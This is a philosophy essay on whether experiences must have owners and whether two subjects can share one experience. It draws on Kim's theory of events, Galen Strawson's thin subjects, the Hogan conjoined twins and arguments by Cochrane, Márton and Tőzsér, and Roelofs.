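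A functionalist can avoid this problem by defining the states and the subject together. On this approach, something is a subject if it contains states that cause one another and cause behaviour in a certain overall pattern. "Belief" and "desire" then name positions in the pattern, and the definitions no longer use the phrase "the same person". It is safer to group the states by whether they interact in the right way than by whether they are in the same body, because grouping by body would merge two patterns if one body contained both. This defines types of state, but we still need to know what makes two tokens of the same type distinct from each other.

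### Telling states apart without persons

Parfit suggests that experiences may owe their identity to the brain events that realise them, or to which they are directly related. Ann's headache and Ben's would then be two because two brains are involved, and we can count brains without first counting persons. Lowe (1991), in *Substance and Selfhood*, rejects the theory that each mental event, such as a headache, is identical to a physical one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edward Jonathan Lowe (1950-2014)*, one of his reasons is that a physical state, such as sitting, affects how a thing fills space, whereas a mental state has no such connection with space. But Parfit's suggestion does not require headaches to be brain events, since it would be enough if each headache depended on its own brain event.

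Lowe (2012), in *Non-Cartesian Substance Dualism*, claims that we can associate a mental state with a body only by way of the person whose body it is, and that examining a brain could never justify the association by itself. This is plausible as a claim about evidence, since a neurologist may have to ask Ann what she feels before he can connect her pain with anything on his screen. But it concerns how we find out which brain event goes with which pain, and that is a separate question from what makes a pain the particular pain it is.

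Parfit's side gets some support from epilepsy patients whose surgeons cut the connections between the two halves of the brain to treat the condition. Parfit describes a simplified version of the experiments, in which a patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right. Asked which colour she sees, she writes "Red" with one hand and "Blue" with the other. She seems to have two streams of consciousness, neither of which includes any awareness of the other. Peacocke pointed out that such a person could have two exactly similar experiences at once, one in each stream. If she is one person, both experiences have the same owner, so something else must make them two.

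McDowell answered that there are two subjects here, one for each stream. Peacocke replied that we do not first count the subjects and then work out how many experiences there are. Lowe holds that a single self could in principle have a divided consciousness, so he could not easily use McDowell's answer. On his view, something other than the owner must sometimes distinguish one experience from another, and the two halves of the brain are the obvious candidates. He could still insist that the owner is part of what makes each experience the one it is, but he would need to say what the owner contributes.

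We could also tell experiences apart by their causes and effects. For example, we can pick out one of the patient's experiences as the one that blue light caused and that led her to write "Blue". This lets us refer to an experience without naming its owner, but it explains less well why there are two. A single flash might produce an experience in each half of the brain, and we would then have to look for separate causes among the nerve signals. If the causes were also experiences, we would need a way to tell those apart too. This method therefore works best when we can trace the causes back to physical events.

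The remaining reply is that mental states and persons can depend on each other without any vicious circle, as chess moves and games do. That is true, but the dependence is harmless in chess because we can also distinguish games by their players and boards. If two pairs of players made exactly the same moves on the same afternoon, we could not tell the games apart by identifying each move only by its game and each game only by its moves. We can likewise distinguish Ann and Ben by their brains, so this reply succeeds if the one from physical realisation does. Someone who thinks that experiences have no such connection with anything physical would have to find another way to break the circle, or accept Lowe's conclusion.

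Even that conclusion would not establish Lowe's own view, on which a person is a substance without parts, distinct from her body though not necessarily separable from it. Someone who thinks that Ann is an animal does not define her by her mental states, and so can accept every step about whose states they are. To rule this view out, Lowe used a different argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Its premise is that if mental states could have existed without a certain thing, that thing is not their subject. Ann's states could have existed without her body as a whole, since she could have lacked some part of it and felt just the same. So the argument concludes that her body is not their subject, and nor, for the same reason, is her brain. But a body still exists after losing a toe, and a brain after losing a neuron. Lowe's examples show at most that Ann's experiences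 do not need every part of her body, and an animal can lose parts and still be the subject of those experiences.

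## Experiences as events that happen to a subject

If Ann is an animal, and that animal is the subject of her experiences, we still need to know why her tasting could not have been Ben's. One of her kidneys could have been his if a surgeon had transplanted it early enough, so anyone who accepts the no-transfer claim should be able to explain why a tasting is different.

A kidney is an object, whereas a tasting is an event. If events in general depend on the things they happen to, we may be able to explain the no-transfer claim without a special theory of the mind.

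### Kim's account of events

Kim (1976), in *Events as Property Exemplifications*, treats an event as a thing having a property at a time. In an example that Taylor uses, the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 is a certain mountain's having the property of erupting over two days in August. Kim writes [x, P, t] for x's having P at t, and gives two conditions:

- **Existence condition.** [x, P, t] exists if and only if x has P at t.
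- **Identity condition.** [x, P, t] and [y, Q, u] are the same event if and only if x = y, P = Q and t = u.

Kim calls x the event's substance, but by "substance" he means only things like tables, atoms, living creatures and bits of bronze. He also uses "event" broadly enough to include a rock's weighing 500 kilograms. The three items in the brackets do not make an event just by existing. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* points out, Oedipus, a time and the property of marrying Jocasta could all exist without his marrying her at that time.

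The property in the brackets gives the event's type, as *Events processes and properties* (2024) explains, and a token of that type is a particular thing having that property at a particular time. Ann's tasting is [Ann, tasting lemon, noon] and Ben's is [Ben, tasting lemon, noon]. Since Ann is not Ben, the identity condition implies two tastings. This argument doesn't rely on their having separate slices of lemon, so it seems to apply even if a surgeon has joined their brains.

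However, it assumes that each tasting has one person as its substance. Kim allows an event to involve several things, as a handshake does, and a tasting that involved Ann and Ben together would be a single event. The substance might also be something smaller than a person. If two houses share a wall, one crack in the wall is a crack in both houses. Similarly, if Ann and Ben shared a patch of brain, and the tasting happened to that patch, both might have the same tasting. So Kim's account doesn't establish the no-sharing claim by itself.

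### Taylor's explanation

Taylor uses Kim's account to explain why an experience could not have had another subject. His argument is this:

1. An event is the very event it is in virtue of its substance, its property and its time.
2. Experiences are events of this kind, and the property is a felt one, such as tasting lemon.
3. The substance of an experience is its subject.
4. So Ann's tasting is the experience it is partly in virtue of Ann, and nobody else could have had it.

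He compares the first step with the chemistry of gold. Having atomic number 79 makes something gold, which explains why gold could not have had a different atomic number. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because gold is a kind and an event is a particular, and that some philosophers reject this view of chemical kinds.

The same account explains why Ann could have existed without the tasting. Erupting in AD 79 is not part of what makes Vesuvius the mountain it is, so it could have existed without erupting then. Likewise, Ann's identity does not depend on the tasting, even though the tasting's identity depends on her. Lowe's circularity argument therefore doesn't undermine Taylor's account, which leaves open what Ann is and does not define her by her experiences.

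Taylor holds that the taste of lemon is a property of Ann, not of her experience, just as what erupts is the mountain, not the eruption. He notes that most philosophers have assumed the opposite, though Martine Nida-Rümelin had already argued against them on other grounds. If he is right, for the experience to occur is just for Ann to be in a certain condition, so we don't have to explain how she comes into contact with an experience that already has a felt quality.

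### Could someone else have taken Sebastian's stroll?

Taylor's first step goes beyond Kim's identity condition. Taylor acknowledges that Kim doesn't put it this way, but thinks the idea is implicit in much of Kim's work. The identity condition specifies when events that actually occur are the same event, but not what an event would have been like if things had gone differently.

Kim makes this point himself, in passages that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Even if we say that physical objects are identical if they coincide completely in space and time, it doesn't follow that an object could only have been where it is. For example, a desk by the door could have stood by the window.

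Kim's example is Sebastian, who takes a stroll in Bologna one night. Kim thinks that this very stroll could have happened a little earlier or later, but he denies that anyone else could have taken it. If Mario had gone instead, "there would have been another stroll, namely Mario's." Kim's identity condition gives the time and the stroller the same role, so his belief that only Sebastian could have taken this stroll must rest on something else.

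Kim's reasoning in the passage is mostly defensive. Mario could have strolled in Sebastian's place, but Kim points out that this does not show that Mario could have taken Sebastian's stroll. That is correct, but it doesn't show that he couldn't have taken it, either. Many people would also say that the same changing of the guard could have taken place with a different guard. Kim himself described the general problem of what is essential to an event as "still open".

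He did accept that events are essentially cases of things having properties at times. If experiences are events in this sense, every experience must happen to something, which supports the ownership claim. But this necessity is *de dicto*, so it doesn't imply that an experience that happened to Ann had to happen to her.

Taylor's first step would close this gap, but it makes the time of an experience as essential as its subject. On this view, if Ann had bitten the lemon a second later, she would have had a different tasting. If she had taken an aspirin, she would have had a different, shorter headache rather than the same one cut short. Taylor accepts a similar result for felt qualities, saying that a slightly milder taste would have been a different experience. But his evidence for the no-transfer claim is how people ordinarily tell experiences apart, and people ordinarily think that an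 aspirin could have shortened *this* headache. One could follow Kim and make only the subject essential, but would then need a reason to treat subjects differently from times.

In *Précis of Events and their Names*, Jonathan Bennett raised another objection, that Kim confuses events with facts. The fact that Quisling betrayed Norway is different from the fact that he did Norway a disservice, but there was only one event, since his betrayal was the disservice. Kim would count two events if betraying and doing a disservice are two properties. If [Ann, tasting lemon, noon] is really the fact that Ann tasted lemon at noon, it could not have been about Ben, but we could not infer from this whether the tasting could have been his.

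One objection to Kim is that if Ann has a mild headache from eleven until two, she also has a headache and a pain, so she seems to undergo three events. Taylor replies that these are three descriptions of one fully specific property. Helen Steward objects that Kim's events are too much like facts to be particulars. Taylor replies that a fact can be a true proposition or a particular thing's having a property, and that Kim's events resemble only the second. This fairly answers Steward, but it doesn't show that a particular thing's having a property is the same as the event we ordinarily call a tasting. Bennett also thought that events were instances of properties, and that this best explained why they have subjects. He objected to how Kim counted events, but not to the idea that they happen to things.

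### Davidson's alternatives

Donald Davidson proposed ways of telling events apart that don't mention what they happen to. He first suggested that events are identical if and only if they have the same causes and effects. He later conceded that this was circular, because causes and effects are themselves events, so we would already need to be able to tell events apart to apply the test. He then adopted W. V. O. Quine's view that events are identical if and only if they occur in the same place at the same time.

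In an ordinary case, both proposals imply that Ann and Ben have two tastings, since they bite different slices and sit in different chairs. After the surgery, the proposals may not imply this. If a tasting occurs wherever the relevant brain activity occurs, and one patch of activity serves both Ann and Ben, Davidson's later view implies there is one tasting. If they both have it, the no-sharing claim is false. Taylor can avoid this result because he distinguishes experiences partly by their subjects.

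Davidson's later view has problems of its own. A metal ball can warm up and rotate during the same minute, and these seem to be two events in one place. The view also doesn't help someone who agrees with Hume that tastes have no location.

Like Kim's identity condition, Davidson's proposals don't settle whether Ann's tasting could have been Ben's. Extending his later proposal to merely possible situations gives a strange answer. If Ben had been in Ann's chair at noon, with his head exactly where hers was, and had tasted lemon there, his tasting would have been where hers actually was, so it would have been her tasting. Anyone who accepts the no-transfer claim must reject this extension, and few others would want to make it.

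Taylor considers whether a follower of Davidson could explain the no-transfer claim by saying that subjects cause their own experiences. If events with different causes are different events, a tasting with a different subject would be a different tasting. Taylor replies that someone who idly watches a bird through a window hardly causes her experience of it. Causing a pain also differs from having it. If you prick me with a toothpick, you are a cause of my pain, so on this proposal you would be related to it as closely as I am. But Davidson was giving a theory of events, not of ownership, so his followers could also reject the no-transfer claim or explain it another way.

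### Tye on laughs and falls

Michael Tye can keep both Davidson's view and the no-transfer claim. According to Taylor, he holds that *every* event necessarily has the substance it actually has. Ann's pain would then depend on her in the same way that laughter depends on the person laughing and a fall depends on the stone that falls, so this dependence would show nothing special about minds.

The dependence also runs only one way in these ordinary cases. The apple could have stayed on the tree, but its fall could not have happened without the apple. The grammar is one-sided too. To use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we speak of "the fall of the apple" but not of "the pomification of the fall".

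Taylor objects that Tye explains one necessary connection by assuming another. He is right, but Tye's answer is still informative because it implies that the explanation does not lie in the nature of consciousness. Taylor's own account also rests on an assumption that a sceptic could question, namely that events owe their identity to their substances.

A more serious problem is that Tye's rule may have exceptions. *Objects, Events, and Property-Instances* says that most events happen to something or someone. But Myles Brand objected to Kim that changes in the weather, in the light or in a magnetic field may not happen to any object, and suggested replacing the object in Kim's account with a region of space and time. If experiences are like lightning, as Lichtenberg's remark suggests, examples of laughs and falls won't show that experiences need owners. The rule also doesn't limit an event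 to one owner, since a kiss has two participants and may need both.

Philosophers also disagree about whether an instance of a property could have belonged to a different object. Suppose two roses match exactly, and each has its own particular redness. If a rose is just a bundle of such instances, its redness doesn't depend on the rose for its identity, so it seems the first rose's redness could have been the second's. If the redness is simply the first rose's being red, it could not have been the second's.

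Opponents of transfer can add that if the two rednesses had swapped places, nothing would have looked or behaved differently. The same is true of two exactly similar tastings. This doesn't prove that the swap is impossible, since two matching coins could also swap places without anyone noticing. But we understand what it means for coins to swap because we could follow each one from pocket to pocket, and nobody has explained how we could follow a redness or a tasting.

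### Galen Strawson's thin subjects

Galen Strawson, the son of P. F. Strawson, has a more drastic explanation of why an experience needs its own subject. He thinks they are the same thing. His *What is the relation between an experience, the subject of the experience* distinguishes three uses of "subject". A thick subject is a whole human being or other animal. A traditional subject is a lasting inner self. Both can exist during dreamless sleep, but a thin subject exists only while it is having an experience.

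Galen Strawson is a materialist, and he takes human thin subjects to be bursts of activity in the brain. He bets that they last no more than about three seconds, so a normal day would contain a great many of them. He compares a thin subject to party lights in the process of flashing in a pattern, rather than to the set that goes back in the box afterwards.

He thinks the ownership claim is obviously true, because an experience is always an experience *for* someone or something. If there could be a pain without a subject, he says, there would be no point in stopping it, because nobody would be suffering. A defender of the no-ownership theory could reply that the pain would be bad in itself, or bad for the bundle that included it. He doesn't think the subject has to be something in addition to the experience, however.

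His argument concerns a thin subject and what he calls the content of its experience. This is the experience's felt character as it occurs on one occasion, so Ben's exactly similar tasting has a different content from Ann's. The argument runs:

1. This content could not have existed without this very subject.
2. This thin subject could not have existed without this very content.
3. If neither of two particular things could exist without the other, they are really one thing.
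4. So the subject is the content, and both are the experience.

The first step is a version of the no-transfer claim, which Strawson treats as clear without argument. The second step goes beyond his definition of a thin subject, which implies that the subject always needs *some* experience, but not that it needs this one. He considers the objection that a thin subject could have carried on if its content had broken off after a millisecond and another had replaced it without a gap, just as President Nixon would still have existed on 4 July 1973 if he had eaten a different breakfast. Strawson replies that the content is the thin subject's "very body", so the subject must end with it. He admits he is more concerned to explain this idea than to argue for it. He also grants that his conclusion seems absurd, which he blames on our habit of drawing a sharp line between objects and their properties.

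If he is right, the three claims are trivially true of thin subjects, because an experience has exactly one thin subject, itself, and could not have had a different one. But Ann is a human being, and on this view her thin subjects are parts of her, as her toes are. We would still have to ask whether a part of Ann could have been part of Ben, or could be part of both. If the surgeon arranged for one burst of activity to lie in two people's brains, one thin subject would be part of two people.

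Taylor objects that the view contradicts the ordinary belief that we could have existed without having a particular experience. His own theory keeps that belief, so he sees no reason to give it up. Galen Strawson can answer that the belief is true of thick subjects. But he, like everyone else, still has to explain why Ann's experiences could not have belonged to another human being.

In *Metaphysics*, part of his book *Selves*, he argues that Descartes also believed in thin subjects, though ones that might be immortal. On this reading, a Cartesian mind is the thinking itself, not something that does the thinking, and Descartes called it a substance in which thoughts inhere because he wanted to avoid trouble with the Church by using the accepted vocabulary. If so, the "thinking thing" that Hobbes and Lichtenberg questioned was nothing more than the thinking. But Descartes also told Hobbes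 that he was distinct from his thought as a thing is distinct from a mode, which fits the usual reading at least as well as this one.

### Does introspection show experiences without bearers?

If experiences have no bearers, there is nothing for these theories to explain. Madden thinks the most interesting support for this no-ownership theory, which he calls the no-bearer theory, comes from introspection. He sits back with his eyes closed and finds a hum of bodily sensation, an orange field with drifting afterimages, the sound of a distant engine and a stale taste of coffee, none of which seems to have a bearer.

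Hume's search for a self had a similar result, and the usual reply is that a bearer might exist without showing up. To block this reply, a no-ownership theorist can add a premise about how much introspection reveals:

1. Introspection reveals the whole basic nature of a conscious experience.
2. It does not reveal that experiences have bearers.
3. If they had bearers, that would be part of their basic nature.
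4. So they have no bearers.

Madden suggests that a critic could reject the first step. For a physicalist, an experience might well be a modification of a brain, and we could not expect to discover this by introspection.

The first step also creates a problem for the theorist, because it commits her to accepting that a taste could exist alone in an empty universe. Introspection doesn't reveal any physical conditions that a taste needs. If it reveals the whole nature of an experience, then by the same reasoning a taste doesn't need any. So she can't say that a taste is like lightning, which needs the right physical conditions but no particular bearer. Madden describes how she might defend the possibility of a solitary taste. We can't imagine one from the inside without imagining someone introspecting it, but perhaps we can conceive of it in another way. Similarly, we may be unable to picture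 a tree without picturing how it looks from somewhere, but there can still be trees that nobody sees.

Madden's other response concerns the second step. Moore's complaint about Wittgenstein also applies to Madden's list, which includes the taste of coffee but not his *awareness* of the taste, and that awareness might have a subject. Moore thought that an experience was a relation between a subject and an object, and several recent philosophers of perception agree. On their view, an experience is like a collision between Alice and Bob, which by its nature involves them both. What we find by introspection might then imply that there is a subject even if we don't find the subject itself, just as we can see part of a circle without seeing its centre.

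Other philosophers think that an experience is a way the subject is, not a relation to an object. To have a sensation of blue is to sense "blue-ly", just as walking slowly is a way of walking. On this view, introspection does make us aware of the subject, because we are aware of it through its experiences. Similarly, we see a table by seeing its colour and shape, and we don't expect to find the table hidden behind them.

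Experiences have bearers on both views, but Madden thinks the relational view is harder for a no-ownership theorist to resist. The theorist can reinterpret a case of sensing blue-ly as a free-standing instance of blue that modifies nobody. Some philosophers already think of a table's brownness this way, as an independent item in the bundle that makes up the table. It is much harder to understand how there could be an instance of colliding with nothing that collides. So if Ann's tasting is a relation between her and the lemon, it needs something that does the tasting. A headache or a gloomy mood doesn't so obviously relate anyone to anything, so it is a better example for the no-ownership theorist than a taste.

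## Conjoined twins, linked brains and the possibility of a shared experience

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, have had connected brains all their lives, unlike Ann and Ben, whose brains are joined by an imaginary surgeon. *How Conjoined Twins Are Making Scientists Question the Concept of Self*, in The Walrus, describes the twins as having a single continuous skull with four cerebral hemispheres. According to Dominus (2011), in *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?*, scans show a thin line running between the two brains. The twins' neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane (not the philosopher Tom Cochrane, who has also written about them), calls it a thalamic bridge because he believes it links one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays most sensory signals to the rest of the brain, so a signal from one girl's eye or skin might reach both brains.

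### What people have seen the twins do

Dominus, a journalist, spent five days with the family when the twins were four. One evening Krista gulped juice through a straw, and Tatiana, who was not looking at her, put a hand just below her breastbone and said "Whoa!" When Dominus tickled Tatiana's foot where Krista couldn't see it, Krista said "Now do me." Dominus also saw the girls name a toy that only the other could see, and point to the spot where someone was touching the other, though at other times they couldn't do these things.

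The girls' doctors did some informal tests. When the twins were two, the neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes, glued electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light in Tatiana's eyes. He recorded a strong response from the back of Krista's brain, where the visual cortex is, and got the same result when the girls swapped roles. He did not publish the results, and some neuroscientists doubt that such a test can show which region responded. Later a neurologist handed Tatiana a toy turkey out of Krista's sight and asked Krista what it was. Krista said "Robin?", which the neurologist thought extraordinarily close.

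Television documentaries from 2014 and 2017 added reports that the philosopher Cochrane discusses in detail. Each twin can move some of the other's limbs, and one can sleep while the other is awake. They say that they talk to each other in their heads. In one scene, Krista says that her sister has a headache, and then both girls howl at the same instant. When asked which of them gets the headache, Tatiana answers "both of us". But after Tatiana landed on her buttock in a sledging accident, Krista said that she had felt it and that it hadn't hurt her.

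This evidence is weak. Dominus found that nobody had done a controlled study, and in 2020 Cochrane still found no thorough first-hand report in the scientific literature. Mind Hacks' *best of both worlds* (2010) warned that the special abilities parents see in their children often disappear in formal tests. David Carmel, a neuroscientist, suggested to Dominus that one twin might pick up cues from the other's tiny movements, which she could feel but not see. The published accounts also disagree about the family's best-known anecdote. In Dominus's version, Krista likes ketchup, and Tatiana tried to scrape it off her own tongue while Krista was eating it. In Cochrane's, Tatiana likes ketchup and Krista objects.

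Carmel's explanation does not fit the strobe test very well, so some signals probably cross from one brain to the other. Better tests would not be hard to design. Cochrane suggests asking the twins to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud together.

### One experience or two

Suppose that someone strokes Krista's cheek and both girls feel it. Cochrane considers whether they might have a single, wholly unified consciousness, but sets this aside, mainly because each seems to feel in control of movements that the other does not. That leaves two readings:

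- **Sharing.** There is one token sensation, and both girls are its subjects. The no-sharing claim is false.
- **Divergence.** There are two tokens, which feel alike because they have a common cause. The signal might branch before either girl feels anything, or Krista's sensation might come first and produce a copy in Tatiana.

The neurosurgeon thinks that in the strobe test, the signal from Tatiana's eyes diverges at her thalamus. One branch goes to her visual cortex and the other crosses the bridge to Krista's, so Krista sees the flash perhaps a few milliseconds later. If so, the twins have two experiences of one flash, just as two televisions can show one football match. The best physical evidence that their brains are connected therefore counts slightly against a shared experience, at least for vision.

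If the twins shared one experience of the stroke, Krista would feel it together with the movement of her left arm, and Tatiana would feel it together with the movement of her right arm, but nobody would feel the two arm movements together. Two experiences could then each be felt together with a third without being felt together with each other, just as Ann and Cara can both live next door to Ben but not to each other. This is hard to imagine for experiences, but it isn't a contradiction.

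### Krista and the toy pony

Peter Langland-Hassan (2015) described a further possibility, which Salisbury (2023) examines at length in *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective*. In a video, the twins' mother covers Krista's eyes, holds a toy pony in front of Tatiana and asks Krista what it is. Krista says "pony". Langland-Hassan supposes that there is one visual experience, in Tatiana's visual cortex, and that the bridge lets Krista introspect it. In a moment of distraction, Krista might then judge "I am seeing a pony". Langland-Hassan argues that she would be right that somebody was having the experience and wrong only about who, because the experience would be in Tatiana's mind, not hers. He claims only that Krista could make this mistake. Madden noted that Ann does not seem able to make the same mistake about being in pain.

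As with the device that told Ben directly of Ann's pain, the no-sharing claim would survive this, but private access would not.

Salisbury objects that Langland-Hassan also allows the experience to contribute to how things feel to Krista. If it does, then Krista is undergoing it and is one of its subjects. She may be wrong about whose eyes and brain it comes from and still be right that she is having it. Salisbury seems right. If things look some way to Krista, it is strange to deny that she is having a visual experience. In that case, she either shares the experience with Tatiana or has one of her own.

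We could say that the sisters take different attitudes to one taste of ketchup, or that the liking and the disgust are parts of two different tastes. Salisbury doesn't think there is a fact about which description is right. A taste of ketchup involves cells on the tongue, nerves, the brainstem, the thalamus and the cortex, and the taste doesn't suddenly become conscious at any point along the way. Salisbury regards the two descriptions as different ways of describing the same facts, each of which may be useful for some purpose.

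A vague boundary between things does not always make it unclear how many there are. Nobody can say exactly where Everest stops and the neighbouring peak of Lhotse starts, but they are two mountains. If Salisbury is right about the twins, however, that also counts against the no-sharing claim, because its defenders usually think it could not be false, and one legitimate way of counting would make it false.

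### Where a pain happens

Cochrane agrees that nothing the twins say or do can settle the matter, but he thinks that general facts about the brain make it likely that they share some experiences. His best case is pain:

1. Neuroscientists have found no single place in the brain where everything comes together and becomes conscious.
2. So each aspect of an experience is probably located where the brain processes that aspect, and the brain doesn't need to copy it somewhere else to make it conscious.
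3. The brain processes some significant aspects of pain in the thalamus or earlier.
4. When Tatiana feels an injury to Krista's right arm, this early processing takes place in Krista's brain, and Tatiana gets the signal by way of it.
5. So the girls share those aspects of the pain.

Other aspects of the pain, such as exactly where it hurts, depend on later processing in each girl's brain and may differ. Cochrane mentions a man with damage to his somatosensory cortex who could no longer locate a pain in his arm but still reported something unpleasant "somewhere between his shoulder and hand". So a person can feel the unpleasantness of a pain without being able to tell exactly where it is. Cochrane also points out that the twins seem to feel each other's pains automatically but have to make an effort to see through each other's eyes.

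The second step is the doubtful one. Tim Bayne holds that the parts of an experience become conscious only as a group, and Jesse Prinz holds that perceptions become conscious only later, when they are available to working memory. On either view, what happens in Krista's thalamus might not be conscious by itself, and the twins might share only the cause of their pains. Cochrane replies that the process that makes brain activity conscious need not be in the same place as that activity. Even if the process involved the whole brain, it could act on the early activity where it occurs. He adds that copying the activity elsewhere would be wasteful, and that evolution tends to reuse what is already there.

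Even if Cochrane is right that nothing is copied, Krista's brain may still make the activity conscious for her while Tatiana's brain separately makes it conscious for Tatiana. The girls would then have one pain if the pain is the activity in the thalamus, but two if it is that activity's being conscious. Cochrane's argument about location does not settle which it is.

### Mary, Juliette and one implant

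Márton and Tőzsér try to make the answer clearer with an invented case. Mary has lost the parts of her brain responsible for pain in the lower back. In one version, surgeons wire the nerves from her back to the healthy brain of Juliette, and signals go on from there to the rest of both brains. In the other version Juliette has the same damage as Mary, and they get a single implant between them, wired to both brains. When something pinches a nerve in Mary's back, the implant responds, the signals travel on, and both women feel back pain. The argument runs roughly as follows:

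1. The very same physical processes are responsible for Mary's pain and for Juliette's.
2. If physicalism is true, a token pain is identical to the physical process responsible for it.
3. So if physicalism is true, Mary's pain and Juliette's pain are both identical to one process, and therefore to each other.
4. Mary is not Juliette, so one pain has two subjects.

Márton and Tőzsér conclude that a physicalist must reject the no-sharing claim, and that anyone who accepts it must believe that experiences belong to immaterial minds. They think that for a physicalist, it is merely a fact about human anatomy that nobody else has my pains, because the nerves that produce them don't run into anybody else's head. They do not say whether we should give up physicalism or the no-sharing claim.

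The first premise is true only if the shared part is enough to produce the pain by itself. But in both versions the signals go on to parts of the brain that the women do not share. Márton and Tőzsér answer that those parts play no role in the pain, because the brain is modular and only certain parts are responsible for any given experience. They cite Phineas Gage, who kept most of his abilities after serious damage to his left frontal lobe. Gage's case shows that people can talk and reason without a particular piece of brain, but not that a small piece could produce a pain on its own. It is far from obvious that the implant would produce any pain if it were running on a laboratory bench, connected to nobody.

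If the implant causes pain only when connected to a working brain, its connection to Mary may be part of the basis of her pain, and its separate connection to Juliette part of the basis of hers. Márton and Tőzsér could treat both connections as background conditions, like a supply of oxygen, which pain requires but does not consist of. They would need a reason for excluding the connections from the basis of the pain. They concede in a note that if some central part of the brain is necessary for every experience, Mary and Juliette would have to share that part too, which would make the story less plausible.

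They also consider an objection in which Mary is an elite soldier, trained to bear pain, so her pain is milder than Juliette's. They reply that a physicalist can't suppose that her high threshold would survive the operation, since it would then not depend on any particular state of her brain. But it might depend on a part of her brain that the surgeons left alone, which is as physical as the implant but isn't shared.

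The second premise is stronger than physicalism, at least as Márton and Tőzsér define it. Their definition requires the physical facts to fix all the others, which could be true even if no pain were identical to a process in an implant. A physicalist who accepts Kim's account of events can count two pains because they happen to two people. One process might be responsible for both, as one bridge's collapse can cut off two villages. Márton and Tőzsér say that philosophers who think brain states *constitute* experiences must also accept that those brain states and experiences are identical, but people often talk of constitution precisely to avoid saying that.

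Márton and Tőzsér have a separate argument against property dualists, who believe that brains have mental properties over and above their physical ones. A property dualist could say that the implant gives rise to two exactly similar pains. Márton and Tőzsér reply that she must then also allow that your own backache might be 342 or 454,627 exactly similar backaches, and that there is no reason to believe in so many. Their reply is fair about one person's backache, but when two people are in pain there is at least some reason to count two pains. The dualist can suppose that the laws linking brains to experiences produce one pain for each person who hurts.

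So the case of Mary and Juliette refutes the no-sharing claim for some physicalists, namely those who identify a token experience with a small, local process in the brain. This view is common enough to make the argument worthwhile.

### Scratches and livers

Luke Roelofs defends sharing in a way that does not depend on physicalism. Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, starts by asking what we mean when we say that an experience can't belong to "another" subject. We might mean a *distinct* subject, one that is not the very same thing. Or we might mean a *discrete* subject, one that has no part in common with the first. Ann and her left hand are distinct, but they are not discrete. This gives two principles:

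- **Strong exclusivity.** A single experience cannot belong to two distinct subjects.
- **Weak exclusivity.** A single experience cannot belong to two discrete subjects.

Roelofs rejects strong exclusivity, the claim that experiences cannot be shared, but keeps the weak principle. If you scratch the roof of a car, you have scratched the car, but there is only one scratch. Likewise, if conjoined twins share a liver that is breaking down alcohol, both twins are metabolising alcohol, but only one process of metabolising is going on. Counting separately for each owner would give silly results. If a person's head, torso and four limbs weigh ten kilograms each, the person weighs sixty kilograms, but adding the weight of the parts to the weight of the whole would give a hundred and twenty.

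We usually tell scratches apart by what they are on, but we make an exception when one of the scratched things is part of the other, or when the two overlap. Roelofs suggests treating experiences the same way. This is a good answer to anyone who argues that there must be two experiences because there are two subjects.

The privacy principle also has a weak version, on which no two *discrete* subjects can know one experience directly. Roelofs had already argued in *Combining Minds* that this preserves what is distinctive about the privacy of experience. Anyone can in principle know a physical fact equally well, but only a subject directly involved in an experience can know it in this special way, even if there are two such subjects. *Shared consciousness and asymmetry* (2022) addresses the related question of whether we still have better access to our own mental states than to someone else's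 when the states belong to both of us. If the Hogans share a headache, neither has better access to it than the other merely by being its subject, though each may still have better access to their own unshared experiences.

Weak exclusivity allows the twins to share an experience only if they overlap. Wittgenstein's conjoined twins, who feel a pain at the place where their bodies join, presumably do. The Hogans overlap if the thalamic bridge is part of both of them. But on Cochrane's account the shared part of the pain may be in Krista's thalamus, and Tatiana can have it only if that thalamus is part of her too. The same applies to Mary when surgeons wire her to Juliette's brain. We could decide that a subject includes whatever her experiences take place in. Mary would then extend into Juliette's head, but weak exclusivity would no longer rule out any sharing, because any two people who shared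 an experience would overlap by definition.

### One taste in two wholes

Basile and Coleman have recently revived James's argument that two minds cannot share an experience if their other experiences differ. It rests on two premises: how an experience feels depends partly on which other experiences are felt with it, and one experience cannot feel two different ways. Apart from the taste of ketchup, Krista and Tatiana have different experiences, so by this argument the taste would feel different to each of them, and there would be two tastes.

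Cochrane denies that the rest of each girl's experience changes the taste itself. Imagine that both girls hear the note D, but Krista hears it with an F sharp and Tatiana with an F natural. The chords sound different, yet the D makes its own contribution to each, and one can pick it out. The sisters could likewise share a flavour and take opposite attitudes to it. Cochrane notes that William Hirstein had raised this possibility in 2012 for a hypothetical connection between brains. If the possibility is real, disagreement about a sensation does not show that two people have separate sensations. Cochrane accepts that a shared part must not change with surroundings that are not shared. He is less sure what to say about an illusion in which identical patches look lighter or darker depending on the colours next to them, and James would have said that the D also changes with the notes around it.

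Roelofs grants both premises but denies that the taste would feel different to each girl. The first premise is only that an experience depends on the experiences it is *united* with, whichever of them a given subject has. Suppose that Krista's taste of ketchup is united with a feeling of pleasure, and that Tatiana has the taste but not the pleasure. The pleasure affects the taste, and since there is only one taste, it feels the same to both girls. The difference between them is that Krista also has the pleasure.

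This removes the contradiction, but it requires a feeling to affect the experience of someone who doesn't have it. Roelofs tries to make that imaginable by comparing it with seeing a coffee cup. You see only the front, but you see it *as* the front of something with a back, so you are aware of the back without seeing it. Similarly, a shared experience might come with a sense of something further that you are not feeling.

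The two replies imply different things about the ketchup. If Cochrane is right, both girls could taste exactly the same flavour and each have a reaction entirely her own. If Roelofs's account applies, and the pleasure and the disgust are both united with a single taste, each feeling should affect how the ketchup tastes to both girls. Tatiana's disgust would contain a trace of Krista's enjoyment. Dominus describes a dinner at which Krista bit into a chicken finger and Tatiana burst into tears and called it "too yucky", while Krista insisted that it was yummy. A four-year-old's outburst is weak evidence, but it seems to fit one flavour with two separate reactions, or simply two tastes, better than it fits Roelofs's account.

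### What would count as evidence

Better experiments could rule out trickery and chance and show which signals cross the bridge between the twins' brains. It is harder to see how they could show whether the twins share one experience or have two. Even if the twins' reports match perfectly, they could come from two matching experiences, and if the reports differ, the twins may be attending differently to one experience.

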